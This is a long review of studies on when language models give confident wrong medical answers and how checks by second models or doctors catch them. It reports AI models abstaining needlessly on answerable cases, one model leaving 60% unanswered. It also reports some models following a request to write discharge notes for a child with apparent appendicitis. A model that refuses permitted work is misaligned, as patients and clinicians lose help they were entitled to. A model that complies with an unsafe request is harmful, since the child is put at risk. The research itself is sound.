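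One model had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of a Harry Potter book. After the child's introduction, it instead named the author, J.K. Rowling, with a probability of 99%. This error differs from the eye model's because this model could produce the correct answer, and nothing in the introduction gave it a reason to change. The error is more like that of the doctor who sees a patient fall over but rules out a stroke because of a clean scan.

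In *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment with more kinds of wording. Even an instruction to be accurate could cause errors. After one such instruction, a model that had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean placed it in the Pacific. Models gave wrong answers to 4% to 14% of the questions they had always answered correctly before, depending on the model and wording.

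With everyday wordings, the models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors. The figures imply that the basic Mistral model made confident errors on about 1 in 100 known questions from one collection and 4 in 100 from the other. These models have at most 27 billion parameters and date from 2024, so the rates may not apply to today's leading models.

The rates may also be too high because the researchers marked answers by comparing them with a single stored answer. The first paper lists six examples of errors made with certainty, and at least two of those answers are defensible. One model answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, which is correct, but the stored answer was "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the remake, but the stored answer was the actress from the original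 series.

In the second paper, the researchers checked 40 answers chosen at random from all those marked wrong and found only one that was essentially correct. But wrongly marked answers are probably more common among those the model was certain of, since a model is more likely to be certain when it is right.

Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make its certainty less useful for spotting errors. In about 20% of its errors, the basic Mistral model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 50%, while the version trained to follow instructions gave at least 90% in about the same share of its errors.

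Simhi and colleagues tested whether the correct information was present in the models by changing their internal values during answering. They calculated the average difference between the values for right and wrong answers, then shifted the values towards those for right answers. On one collection of questions, this corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly every time, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions it had never answered correctly.

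This supports treating the two kinds of error as different faults, although the test did not separate confident errors from uncertain ones. It also left roughly four fifths of the errors uncorrected, even on questions the model had earlier answered correctly six times out of six.

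## Do language models notice that deciding facts are missing?

Language models often answer a medical question even when a fact that would settle it is missing. Sometimes a model mentions the gap but then assumes the missing result was normal. Instructions to be cautious reduce these errors but also make some models decline questions they could have answered.

An uncertainty estimate can look reassuring even when information is missing. But a language model can also reason in words about what it has not been told, then ask for it or decline to answer (abstention). AI researchers have borrowed the term "premature closure" from medicine to describe a model answering when it should have asked or abstained.

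### Exam questions without a right answer

A simple test is to delete the correct option from a multiple-choice question. Handler, Bedi and Shah did this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), using 250 questions from MedQA, a collection modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 245 from AfriMed-QA, which draws on African medical schools. They mixed these with equal numbers of intact questions without telling the models which were which. The instructions allowed a model to abstain if no option was appropriate.

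A second, cautious prompt required the models to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The table shows how often each model chose an answer when none was right.

| Model | MedQA, standard prompt | MedQA, cautious prompt | AfriMed-QA, standard prompt | AfriMed-QA, cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
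| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

On average, the cautious prompt reduced these answers from about 70% to 48% on both collections. Several of these models now have newer versions, whose rates may differ.

One objection is that the models were just following exam rules. A student who finds no good option picks the least bad one, and if a question asks for the best next step, the second-best may still be reasonable. The option to abstain weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because the standard prompt also asked for the best answer. The cautious prompt is a fairer test because it said that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. Even with that prompt, the models answered about half of the questions that had no right answer.

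The cautious prompt also showed that the models could partly distinguish altered questions from intact ones. In the four models other than Grok 3, it reduced answers to the altered questions by about 18 percentage points but accuracy on the intact ones by only 1 point. Random abstention would have lowered accuracy on the intact questions far more. The models may have abstained on more than 1% of the intact questions, because abstaining does not lower accuracy when the model would have answered incorrectly. Grok 3 improved most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

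Deleting an option leaves all the facts about the patient in place. The test is therefore more like the Berlin experiment in which students received a list without the right diagnosis than like a case where nobody has examined the patient's eyes.

### Questions that leave out the context

Handler and colleagues also used 861 questions from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Physicians had judged that 361 of these questions lacked necessary context. Of those, 180 described something potentially urgent and 181 did not.

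The models answered without seeking clarification in 73% (GPT-5.4) to 96% (DeepSeek R1) of cases when the questions had no signs of danger. They failed on only 5% to 36% of the potentially urgent questions. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to signs of danger but not to missing context.

The results for low-risk and urgent questions are harder to compare than they seem because the two had different standards. A model had to ask for more information to pass a low-risk question, but for an urgent one it had to direct the person to suitable care. It could do that by recommending an emergency department without noticing that anything was missing.

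The rates for low-risk questions also overstate how often the models made confident errors. In one example, a person described recurrent hand tremors with almost no context. Grok 3 gave a detailed list of possible causes, offered some interim advice and recommended a follow-up visit. Asking about the person's medicines might have shortened the list, but the model did not commit to a wrong diagnosis. The standard prompt had also asked for a "clear, direct" response, which does little to encourage questions.

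Prompting the models to express uncertainty when they lacked information, but not to ask for it, reduced failures across the 861 questions by only 4 to 8 points.

Handler and colleagues also tested the models on another 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers. The models gave inappropriate guidance in 59% to 91% of these, and in 51% to 82% with the cautious prompt. Not all of these failures involve missing facts. One question described a 5-year-old with typical signs of appendicitis and asked for notes to send the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 had the distinguishing findings but followed the instruction anyway, in some replies while naming appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis.

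### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

To measure whether a model answers too early, researchers need to know when it has enough evidence. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to identify that point in 1,050 cases from published reports. A model saw ten possible diagnoses, one of them correct, and then received the patient's findings one at a time. After each finding, it could wait for the next or give a final answer. The researchers told it to answer as soon as the evidence ruled out every diagnosis but one.

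In one case, a 56-year-old man had been slowly losing hearing in his right ear. The first eight findings, including a clay-like substance in the middle ear, did not settle the diagnosis. The ninth, a laboratory report of branched fungal threads, identified a ball of fungus.

Three AI models independently marked the point in each case where the evidence became sufficient, and Feng and colleagues kept only the cases where all three chose the same point. On average, that point was the 21st of about 26 findings. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds checked 200 cases and, by majority vote, judged 94% of them accurately labelled.

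Feng and colleagues then tested nine other models. To find out how much better the models would have done by waiting, they reran every case in which a model had answered too soon. Whenever the model tried to answer before the marked point, they removed the answer from the conversation and supplied the next finding. From the marked point on, the model could answer or wait, as before. The last two columns of the table cover only these rerun cases.

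| Model | Answered too early | Never answered | Right originally | Right after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 0% | 10% | 56% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 1% | 19% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 18% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 5% | 33% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 41% | 10% | 43% | 81% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 9% | 47% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25% | 37% | 37% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 34% | 46% | 80% |
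| Kimi K2.6 | 17% | 31% | 46% | 77% |

The delay raised accuracy on these cases by 30 to 48 points. In a separate check, Feng and colleagues took the cases where the model's early diagnosis was wrong and showed it the evidence up to the marked point. The model then ranked the right disease first in 49% to 78% of them. In those cases, it could interpret the evidence but had answered before receiving it. In the remaining 22% to 51%, more evidence was not enough, so the model probably also lacked some knowledge.

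A hospital could not use this intervention, because nobody treating a new patient knows in advance which finding will settle the diagnosis. Its benefit also depends on how often a model answers early. Accuracy across all 1,050 cases rose by 45 points for Qwen3-8B but by only 5 for Kimi K2.5. Waiting carried no penalty in this test, whereas a doctor sometimes has to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain.

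### Longer reasoning and earlier answers

Seven of the nine models have a mode that writes out their reasoning before they respond. With this mode on, they answered too early in 94% to 99.7% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of early answers rose from 25% to 97% with the mode on, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 71% to 29%. Longer reasoning cannot supply a finding the models have not yet been given, and here it seems to have helped them justify a diagnosis without it.

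In the six Qwen models, the leading diagnosis was on average at least 99 percentage points more probable than the runner-up, yet only 11% to 38% of their answers were right. That margin is partly a result of the method, because Feng and colleagues read the probabilities after the model had written its reasoning, which may already have named the answer. But anyone who relied on those probabilities would have accepted nearly all of the wrong diagnoses.

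The models' decisions also depended on text that carries no diagnostic information. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues either repeated an earlier finding or added an irrelevant sentence, such as a remark about sunny weather. Both additions have a likelihood ratio of 1, so a model should respond identically to them, but its next response differed in 6% to 34% of comparisons, depending on the model.

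Reordering the early findings changed the final outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons. Some of this is general instability, because giving the ten candidates different letters also changed the outcome in 10% to 29%.

### Which facts do models ask for?

The models in that test received every finding if they waited long enough, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on that decision, using 20 difficult blood cancer cases that a haematologist wrote for the study. Each case had three rounds, from the first visit to the final treatment plan. In each round, a model could request one piece of information at a time before giving a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a plan.

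The models made an average of 7.5 requests in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, which included genetic results that doctors need to choose a treatment.

One patient was a 78-year-old man with a fever, a cough, worsening fatigue and a poor appetite. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any information, although its written reasoning listed a blood count among the investigations to order. The blood count would have shown the immature cells of acute leukaemia, which 22 other models diagnosed in the same round. The man did have septic shock and the emergency treatment was reasonable, but the diagnosis was incomplete and the plan did not address his leukaemia.

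In another case, a 32-year-old woman had a lymphoma, and a genetic test would show whether it was an aggressive "double-hit" form. The model GPT-OSS 20B could get the result by asking, and it wrote that it needed to request the test. Instead, it reasoned that without the result, "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit" (DLBCL is diffuse large B-cell lymphoma), and it recommended the standard treatment. The woman had the double-hit form, which needs more intensive treatment.

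Models that obtained more of the available information scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69). Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The two examples fit that conclusion, but the correlation supports it only weakly, because a better model may both request more useful information and interpret it better. GLM 4.7 made more requests per round than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (5.6 compared with 4.3) but scored lower (50% compared with 65%).

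Models also lost marks for reasons unrelated to missing data. In a case of relapsed leukaemia, some had the relevant mutation result but used an outdated classification of the disease. A more direct test would be to give a model the results it had not requested, much as Feng and colleagues did with their delay.

A doctor who reads a model's explanation may not notice what is missing. Braitsch and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the written reasoning of 17 models. It rated 91% of the explanations above a threshold for high quality and found reasoning errors in only 9%. But it judged errors against the information the model had at the time and did not count incomplete investigation. By that standard, a model can reason well from the facts it has and still miss the disease because it never asked for the others.

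### Missing results treated as normal

A missing fact does not always matter, so a model also needs to recognise when it can answer without one. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, tested this with 16 medical scoring systems. Each system gives points for certain findings and compares the total with a threshold. If some findings are missing, the lowest possible total comes from giving each missing item its minimum points, and the highest from giving each its maximum. There are then three possibilities:

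- lowest total ≥ threshold: the patient meets the criterion
- highest total < threshold: the patient does not meet it
- lowest total < threshold ≤ highest total: nobody can tell yet

The Apgar score rates newborns on five items worth up to 2 points each, and a total of 7 or more is normal. One baby in the test had 7 points from four items, with no information on muscle tone. The total must be between 7 and 9, so the score is normal whatever the muscle tone. GPT-5.2 replied that it could not tell whether the score was normal, because one item was missing.

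Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite error with a man who had acute pancreatitis. On the Glasgow-Imrie score, 3 or more points out of 8 mean severe disease. The man scored no points on four items, and the other four were blood results missing from the case, so his total could be anything from 0 to 4. The model listed the missing results and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for him to meet the criterion, but still concluded that he did not meet it.

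His disease may well have been mild, but the question was whether he met the criterion, and "unable to determine" was a permitted answer. The four results could have changed the conclusion in ways the model's own output had described.

Watanabe and colleagues tested eight models, each only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. With complete information, the models were right at least 93% of the time. When the prompt asked only for a judgment and missing items left the answer open, the models reported this in only 11% (GPT-5.2) to 64% (Llama 4 Maverick) of cases.

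A physician classified the 125 errors that the models made when asked to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model assumed plausible values for the missing items. In 18 others, it abstained or chose the more severe category because information was missing.

Assuming that an unmentioned condition is absent can be reasonable. A doctor describing a patient with an irregular heartbeat would normally mention a past stroke, so the omission is some evidence that there was none. This reasoning is much weaker for a blood test, because a result may be missing only because nobody ordered the test.

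Asking the models to check their own answers did not help. Each model saw the case and its answer again in a separate session and judged whether the answer was correct. With the simplest prompt, o3-pro approved all 32 of its answers to cases that nobody could settle, although only 11 were right.

Watanabe and colleagues did not test any doctors. They argue that human performance is theoretically 100% because the task only requires applying fixed rules. That figure describes someone who applies the rules perfectly rather than a busy doctor, so the results do not show that models are worse than doctors at this task.

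### The cost of caution

Watanabe and colleagues also tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, warned strongly against mistakes, and told the model to choose "unable to determine" when unsure. The table gives the average across the eight models.

| Prompt | Recognised that the answer was open | Answered correctly despite missing items |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 45% | 88% |
| Step by step | 56% | 90% |
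| Step by step with a warning | 64% | 85% |

Step-by-step reasoning helped here, whereas it led to earlier answers in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. This may be because a scoring system, unlike most diagnoses, has a fixed list of items, so a model that writes them out can detect which are blank.

The warning improved the models' accuracy by about 9 points on open cases but reduced it by about 4 points on cases they could have settled. The results for individual models do not support Watanabe and colleagues' claim that reducing premature judgments "inevitably" increases needless abstention. With the warning, GPT-4o improved on both kinds of case, and Gemini 3 Pro recognised more open cases while still settling all the others. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy on cases it could have settled fell the most, from 81% to 62%. Each of these figures comes from only 21 to 30 cases, so the differences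 between models are uncertain.

Handler and colleagues did not find this drawback in HealthBench questions that contained enough context. The models asked for clarification or referred the person elsewhere in 3.5% of cases with either prompt.

Needless abstention could delay treatment or lead to unnecessary tests, but neither group measured harm to patients. Whether caution is worthwhile depends on how often the missing facts matter and which error is worse. Examining a patient's eyes before ruling out a stroke takes a few minutes, but a patient in septic shock could die if doctors wait for every result before starting treatment.

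### Giving models the distinguishing findings

A cautious prompt mostly makes a model less willing to answer. Feng and colleagues tried to make models better at judging when the evidence is sufficient. They built a library from published case reports, leaving out those used in their test, that explains which findings separate diseases with similar symptoms. After each new finding, their system works as follows:

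1. It retrieves the library's pages on the candidate diseases.
2. The model proposes a diagnosis or waits.
3. The same model, in a separate conversation, checks whether the findings support that diagnosis over its rivals and whether any missing information could change the choice.
4. A program confirms that the passages cited as evidence really appear in the patient's record.

The system gives an answer only if the proposal passes both checks. Each cell in the table shows the figure for the model alone, then the figure for the model with the system. Cases without an answer count as wrong.

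| Model | Correct diagnoses | Answered too early | Never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34% → 85% | 11% → 11% | 60% → 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% → 78% | 50% → 20% | 5% → 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61% → 76% | 50% → 15% | 3% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% → 68% | 22% → 18% | 39% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% → 63% | 36% → 14% | 16% → 6% |

Claude Opus 4.8 mainly had the opposite fault from the Qwen models. Without the system, it was right in about 85% of the cases it answered, but it left 60% of cases unanswered even after receiving all the evidence. The system helped it mostly by getting it to answer.

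In a smaller test on 200 cases, removing the library lowered accuracy by 9 to 14.5 points, and removing the model's second check lowered it by 3.5 to 9 points. The library resembles the lessons on chronic diarrhoea and jaundice that improved Brazilian residents' diagnoses, since both cover the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

The table may overstate the reduction in early answers. On its own, Kimi K2.6 answered too early in 50% of cases in this experiment, but in only 17% of the same 1,050 cases in the first experiment. The system's 20% would be no improvement on that earlier result. Every case also came with a list of ten candidate diseases that included the right one, which a doctor with a new patient cannot count on.

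## Can a second model or a person catch a confident error?

A second model can catch some confident errors, because models with different training don't always fail on the same questions. But the most accurate models often give the same wrong answers. A doctor and a model are less likely to make the same error, so each can correct the other, although a model's wrong answer can easily mislead a doctor who sees it. If the case notes lack the distinguishing finding, a second model or doctor reading the same notes is little help.

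Feng and colleagues had a model check its own diagnosis in a separate conversation. A developer could have a different model or a doctor do the check instead.

### A second model's surprise

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a low-compute way to check one model's answer with a second model. The second model reads the question and the first model's answer without generating its own, and a program records the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in that answer. Low probabilities suggest that the answer may be wrong.

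For an answer of T tokens, let p₁ to p_T be the probabilities that the second model gives them, each based on the question and the tokens before it. The score is

surprise = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T)

For an answer of one token, this is simply 1/p. In one example, a small Llama model answers "1942" when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War. Suppose the second model gives "1942" a probability of 2%. Its surprise is then 50. If the first model had answered "1941" and the second gave that 90%, the surprise would be only 1.1. (Both probabilities are illustrative.)

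This surprise score can be high even when the two models agree, for example if the first writes "heart attack" where the second gives "myocardial infarction" a much higher probability. Gorbett and Jana therefore also calculate the second model's average entropy, which is less sensitive to wording. Entropy is high when the second model spreads its probability across many possible next tokens.

### Which errors does the second model find?

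Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models with at most 8 billion parameters. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first. The table compares the average AUROC of the first model's entropy with that of the better of the two new scores.

| Questions | First model's entropy | Better score from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exams | 0.59 | 0.73 |
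| School mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, with a passage to read | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Trivia, without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Only the exam questions show a large advantage. Picking the better score in each row also makes the method look better than it would in practice, because a developer without marked answers would not know which score to use.

The results behind these averages varied widely between pairs of models. On the exam questions, the OLMo model's entropy ranked its errors no better than chance (0.50), while a similar-sized Qwen model's surprise at OLMo's answers scored 0.90. On trivia questions that came with a passage, the same Qwen model checked a Mistral model of nearly equal accuracy. Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85.

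Gorbett and Jana attribute the second result to gaps in knowledge that the two models share. Wording may also have contributed, because scoring Mistral's answers by how unlikely Mistral itself rated them did even worse (0.30).

The paper presents the method as a way to find confident errors, but these averages cover errors of every kind. A more relevant test used a Llama model to check OLMo's exam answers. Llama's surprise was about nine times as high when OLMo was wrong and Llama was right as in the other cases, whereas OLMo's entropy hardly varied. OLMo's entropy therefore gave little sign of these errors, but Llama's surprise exposed them when Llama was right.

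The second model can also answer the question itself, so that the two answers can be compared, but this takes more computation. For pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, this check scored 0.76 on exams and 0.90 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.62 for surprise. But in one of the mathematics pairs, the second model was right 90% of the time and the first only 24%. With a gap that large, it would be simpler to use the second model's answers. The surprise score is mainly useful for saving computation, since a developer can run the less demanding model and call the better one only when the score is high.

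### When two models make the same mistake

Comparing two models' answers gives no warning if both choose the same wrong one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. The Helm leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, and the one from the company Hugging Face had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions.

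When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On Helm, being from the same company raised the agreement rate by about 2 percentage points, and an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. A checker from another company may therefore still make the same errors. One Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

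A likelihood ratio shows how much such overlap weakens agreement as evidence. Suppose that two models each get 200 of 1,000 four-option questions wrong, including 100 that both get wrong. On those 100, they choose the same wrong option 60 times, as on Helm. (The other numbers are only illustrative.)

| Second model's answer | First model right | First model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 700 | 60 |
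| Different | 100 | 140 |

The second model agrees with 87.5% of the first model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the first model is right from 80% to 92%. If the models made errors independently and chose wrong options at random, the ratio would be 12 and agreement would raise the chance to 98%. About 13 of the first model's 200 wrong answers would then go undetected, instead of 60.

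The Helm figure may exaggerate the problem if some questions have the wrong answer stored as correct. Accurate models would tend to agree on the right answer to those questions and be scored as wrong.

Shared errors also distort the results when developers use one model to grade others. Kim and colleagues marked each model's answers by comparing them with those of a "judge" model. This method overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers that matched the judge's were marked correct. It underrated more accurate models because their correct answers were marked wrong whenever the judge had made an error.

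### Are the shared errors confident?

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also examines confidence, using 46 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Ding sampled repeated answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three of Anthropic's Claude models, and measured confidence as the share of samples with the most common answer.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 and each Claude model chose the same wrong option. The last column adjusts for the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters.

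| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

For these shared errors, about 85% of GPT-4.1's samples and 78% of the Claude models' samples gave the same answer, on average. A hospital that sampled both models repeatedly would therefore often have seen both consistently give the same wrong answer.

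This is only a handful of questions, and the result for Opus 4.7 could be chance (p = 0.07). The three comparisons also overlap, since all four models got the same six questions wrong. On one of these, every model chose D although the stored answer was B, so the stored answer may be wrong. Ding calls the comparison exploratory.

### Does a reviewer need to be a different model?

In multiple-choice tests, two wrong answers can easily match because there are few to choose from. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used a more open task, in which reviewers had to find errors in computer code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced all 30 pieces and then planted five errors in each.

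Some reviews took place in the conversation where Claude had written the work. In others, Claude reviewed the work in a fresh conversation, or a different model reviewed it. The last three reviewers in the table saw only the work, not the original request.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reported problems that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 28% | 26% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 23% | 21% |
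| Claude, fresh conversation | 27% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% |

On a score that combines both columns, the second review in the same conversation did significantly worse than the fresh review, and the other reviews did not differ significantly from the fresh one. Reported problems that matched no planted error may have been real, because the work could contain other faults.

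Using GPT-5.4 alongside Claude caught more errors than using it instead of Claude. In the first run, Claude in a fresh conversation found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found the same 35 errors, so together they found 85 (57%). Two fresh reviews by Claude found 64 (43%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models.

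The two reviewers found 35 of the same errors, compared with about 24 if they had found errors independently. Both missed 65. Omissions were especially hard to find. Claude, in a fresh conversation, found 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functions. GPT-5.4, this time given the original request, found 58% and 21%, respectively.

These figures are rough. A program matched the reported problems to the planted errors by line number and keywords, and Song did not check the matches by hand. The planted errors were described in Korean while many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the program may have undercounted Claude's findings. The mixed pair also did best in the first run. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

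### Combining doctors and models

Doctors learn from patients and colleagues as well as from text, so they may make different mistakes from language models. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, tested this with 2,133 written cases from an online platform for doctors, for which physicians had submitted 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. The researchers asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for the five most probable diagnoses in each case.

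They then merged the lists by computer. A diagnosis earned a full point for first place, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for the accuracy of its source. Suppose a model with weight 1 ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot second, while a physician with weight 0.8 names only the clot. Pneumonia earns 1 point and the clot 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, so the clot comes first. (These weights are only illustrative.)

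Groups that included both doctors and models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding one doctor improved every model's results, even though four of the five models did better than the average doctor.

This worked because physicians and models made different errors. The models left the right diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, usually first. Physicians missed the right diagnosis in 49% of all cases, and the models listed it in 31% to 51% of those. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they chose the same one less often than two models did. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so the points for wrong answers are spread across many of them, while the points for the right answer add up.

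The five models in this experiment date from early 2024 or before, and the benefit may be smaller with newer ones. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI's later model o3 listed the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A doctor can still correct a model that is much more accurate overall, but it is harder to know when the doctor is right.

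Zöller and colleagues also combined the lists afterwards, so no physician saw a model's answer before giving their own. In a hospital, the doctor will often see the model's answer first.

### When the doctor sees the model's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI program. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

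| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even with the image in front of them, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a wrong suggestion. Some of the difference between their ratings after correct and wrong suggestions comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The comparison doesn't include ratings made without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the difference is harm from wrong ones.

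Training physicians to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

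Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91% in the other group. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, the reasoning score on those cases was about 28 points lower. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. This trial also lacked a group without AI advice.

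One possible remedy is to ask doctors whether the computer might be wrong. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 physicians the medical histories of 20 patients, each with a computer-generated list of ten possible diagnoses. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians had to say whether the correct diagnosis was on the list before they moved on.

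When the right diagnosis was on the list, these physicians said so in 87 of 100 judgments. When it was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100 and said it was there in the other 64. A "yes" from a physician had a likelihood ratio of 87/64, or about 1.4, and raised the chance that the list contained the diagnosis from 50% to 58%. The physicians who were asked whether the list contained the diagnosis made the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases and the others in 46%, a difference that could be due to chance. With only ten physicians in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from asking.

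AHRQ warns that human review of AI output relies on people reviewing it effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Evidence from real care is less worrying so far. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who didn't. But the comparison did not single out the chatbot's errors, so it doesn't show what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

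### Who should answer first?

A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before seeing the model's answer has at least considered the case independently. But the doctor can then influence the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues found this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, the trial described earlier of a customised GPT model that compares its assessment with the clinician's. In one version, the clinicians pasted their answers into the conversation with the case, and the model was instructed to disregard those answers while making its own assessment.

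Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the model answered first with 29 in which it had already seen the clinician's answers. The model's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of the first group and 48% of the second. Some overlap is natural, but the difference suggests that the model's second opinion was often not independent. A simple solution is to withhold the clinician's diagnoses until the model has given its own.

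Overall scores did not differ significantly between the two versions, but clinicians scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first. In the version where clinicians answered first, seeing the model's assessment improved their score for these decisions in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. These results are compatible with the experiments on automation bias. If a model is usually right, doctors who follow it will do better on average, but they will also be less likely to correct it when it is wrong.

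### Another reader or other facts?

A second reader can correct the first by interpreting the same facts better, or by having facts that the first reader lacked. Most of these experiments tested only better interpretation. On the platform used by Zöller and colleagues, editors had confirmed that each case contained enough information for the right diagnosis, so a physician who corrected a model there had noticed or understood something already in the text.

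The physicians in Sakamoto's experiment read histories that patients had entered on a tablet, the same information the computer had used to make its list of possible diagnoses. One patient had a heart attack, but the physicians could not order a heart tracing or a blood test. They may therefore have sometimes failed to notice that a diagnosis was missing from the list because they lacked evidence, rather than because they trusted the computer too much.

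Suppose the notes on the 1,000 patients with vertigo mention only vomiting and unsteadiness, and a model calls every case harmless. A second model or a doctor who sees only these notes may disagree with some of the answers, but nothing in the notes would make either disagree more often about the 100 patients with a stroke.

A careful second reader could still point out that nobody has examined the patients' eyes. This is true of all 1,000 patients, so it would not identify the strokes, but it would give someone a reason to do the examination. The examiner could find most of the strokes without being a better diagnostician than either model.

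## What else reveals errors about which a model is certain?

The most dependable method is to check a random sample of the model's confident answers against the truth. This works even when the model has lost the distinguishing information, but finding rare errors takes many checks. An adaptive search for clusters of errors or a check of the model's internal values can be faster if something in the data still sets the errors apart. If nothing does, someone has to collect new information.

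### Checking a random sample

Suppose that 1% of a model's confident answers are wrong. If someone checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the answers about which a model is certain are wrong, checking 299 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. So if 300 random checks find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. For an error rate of 0.1%, the same chance of finding an error takes about 3,000 checks.

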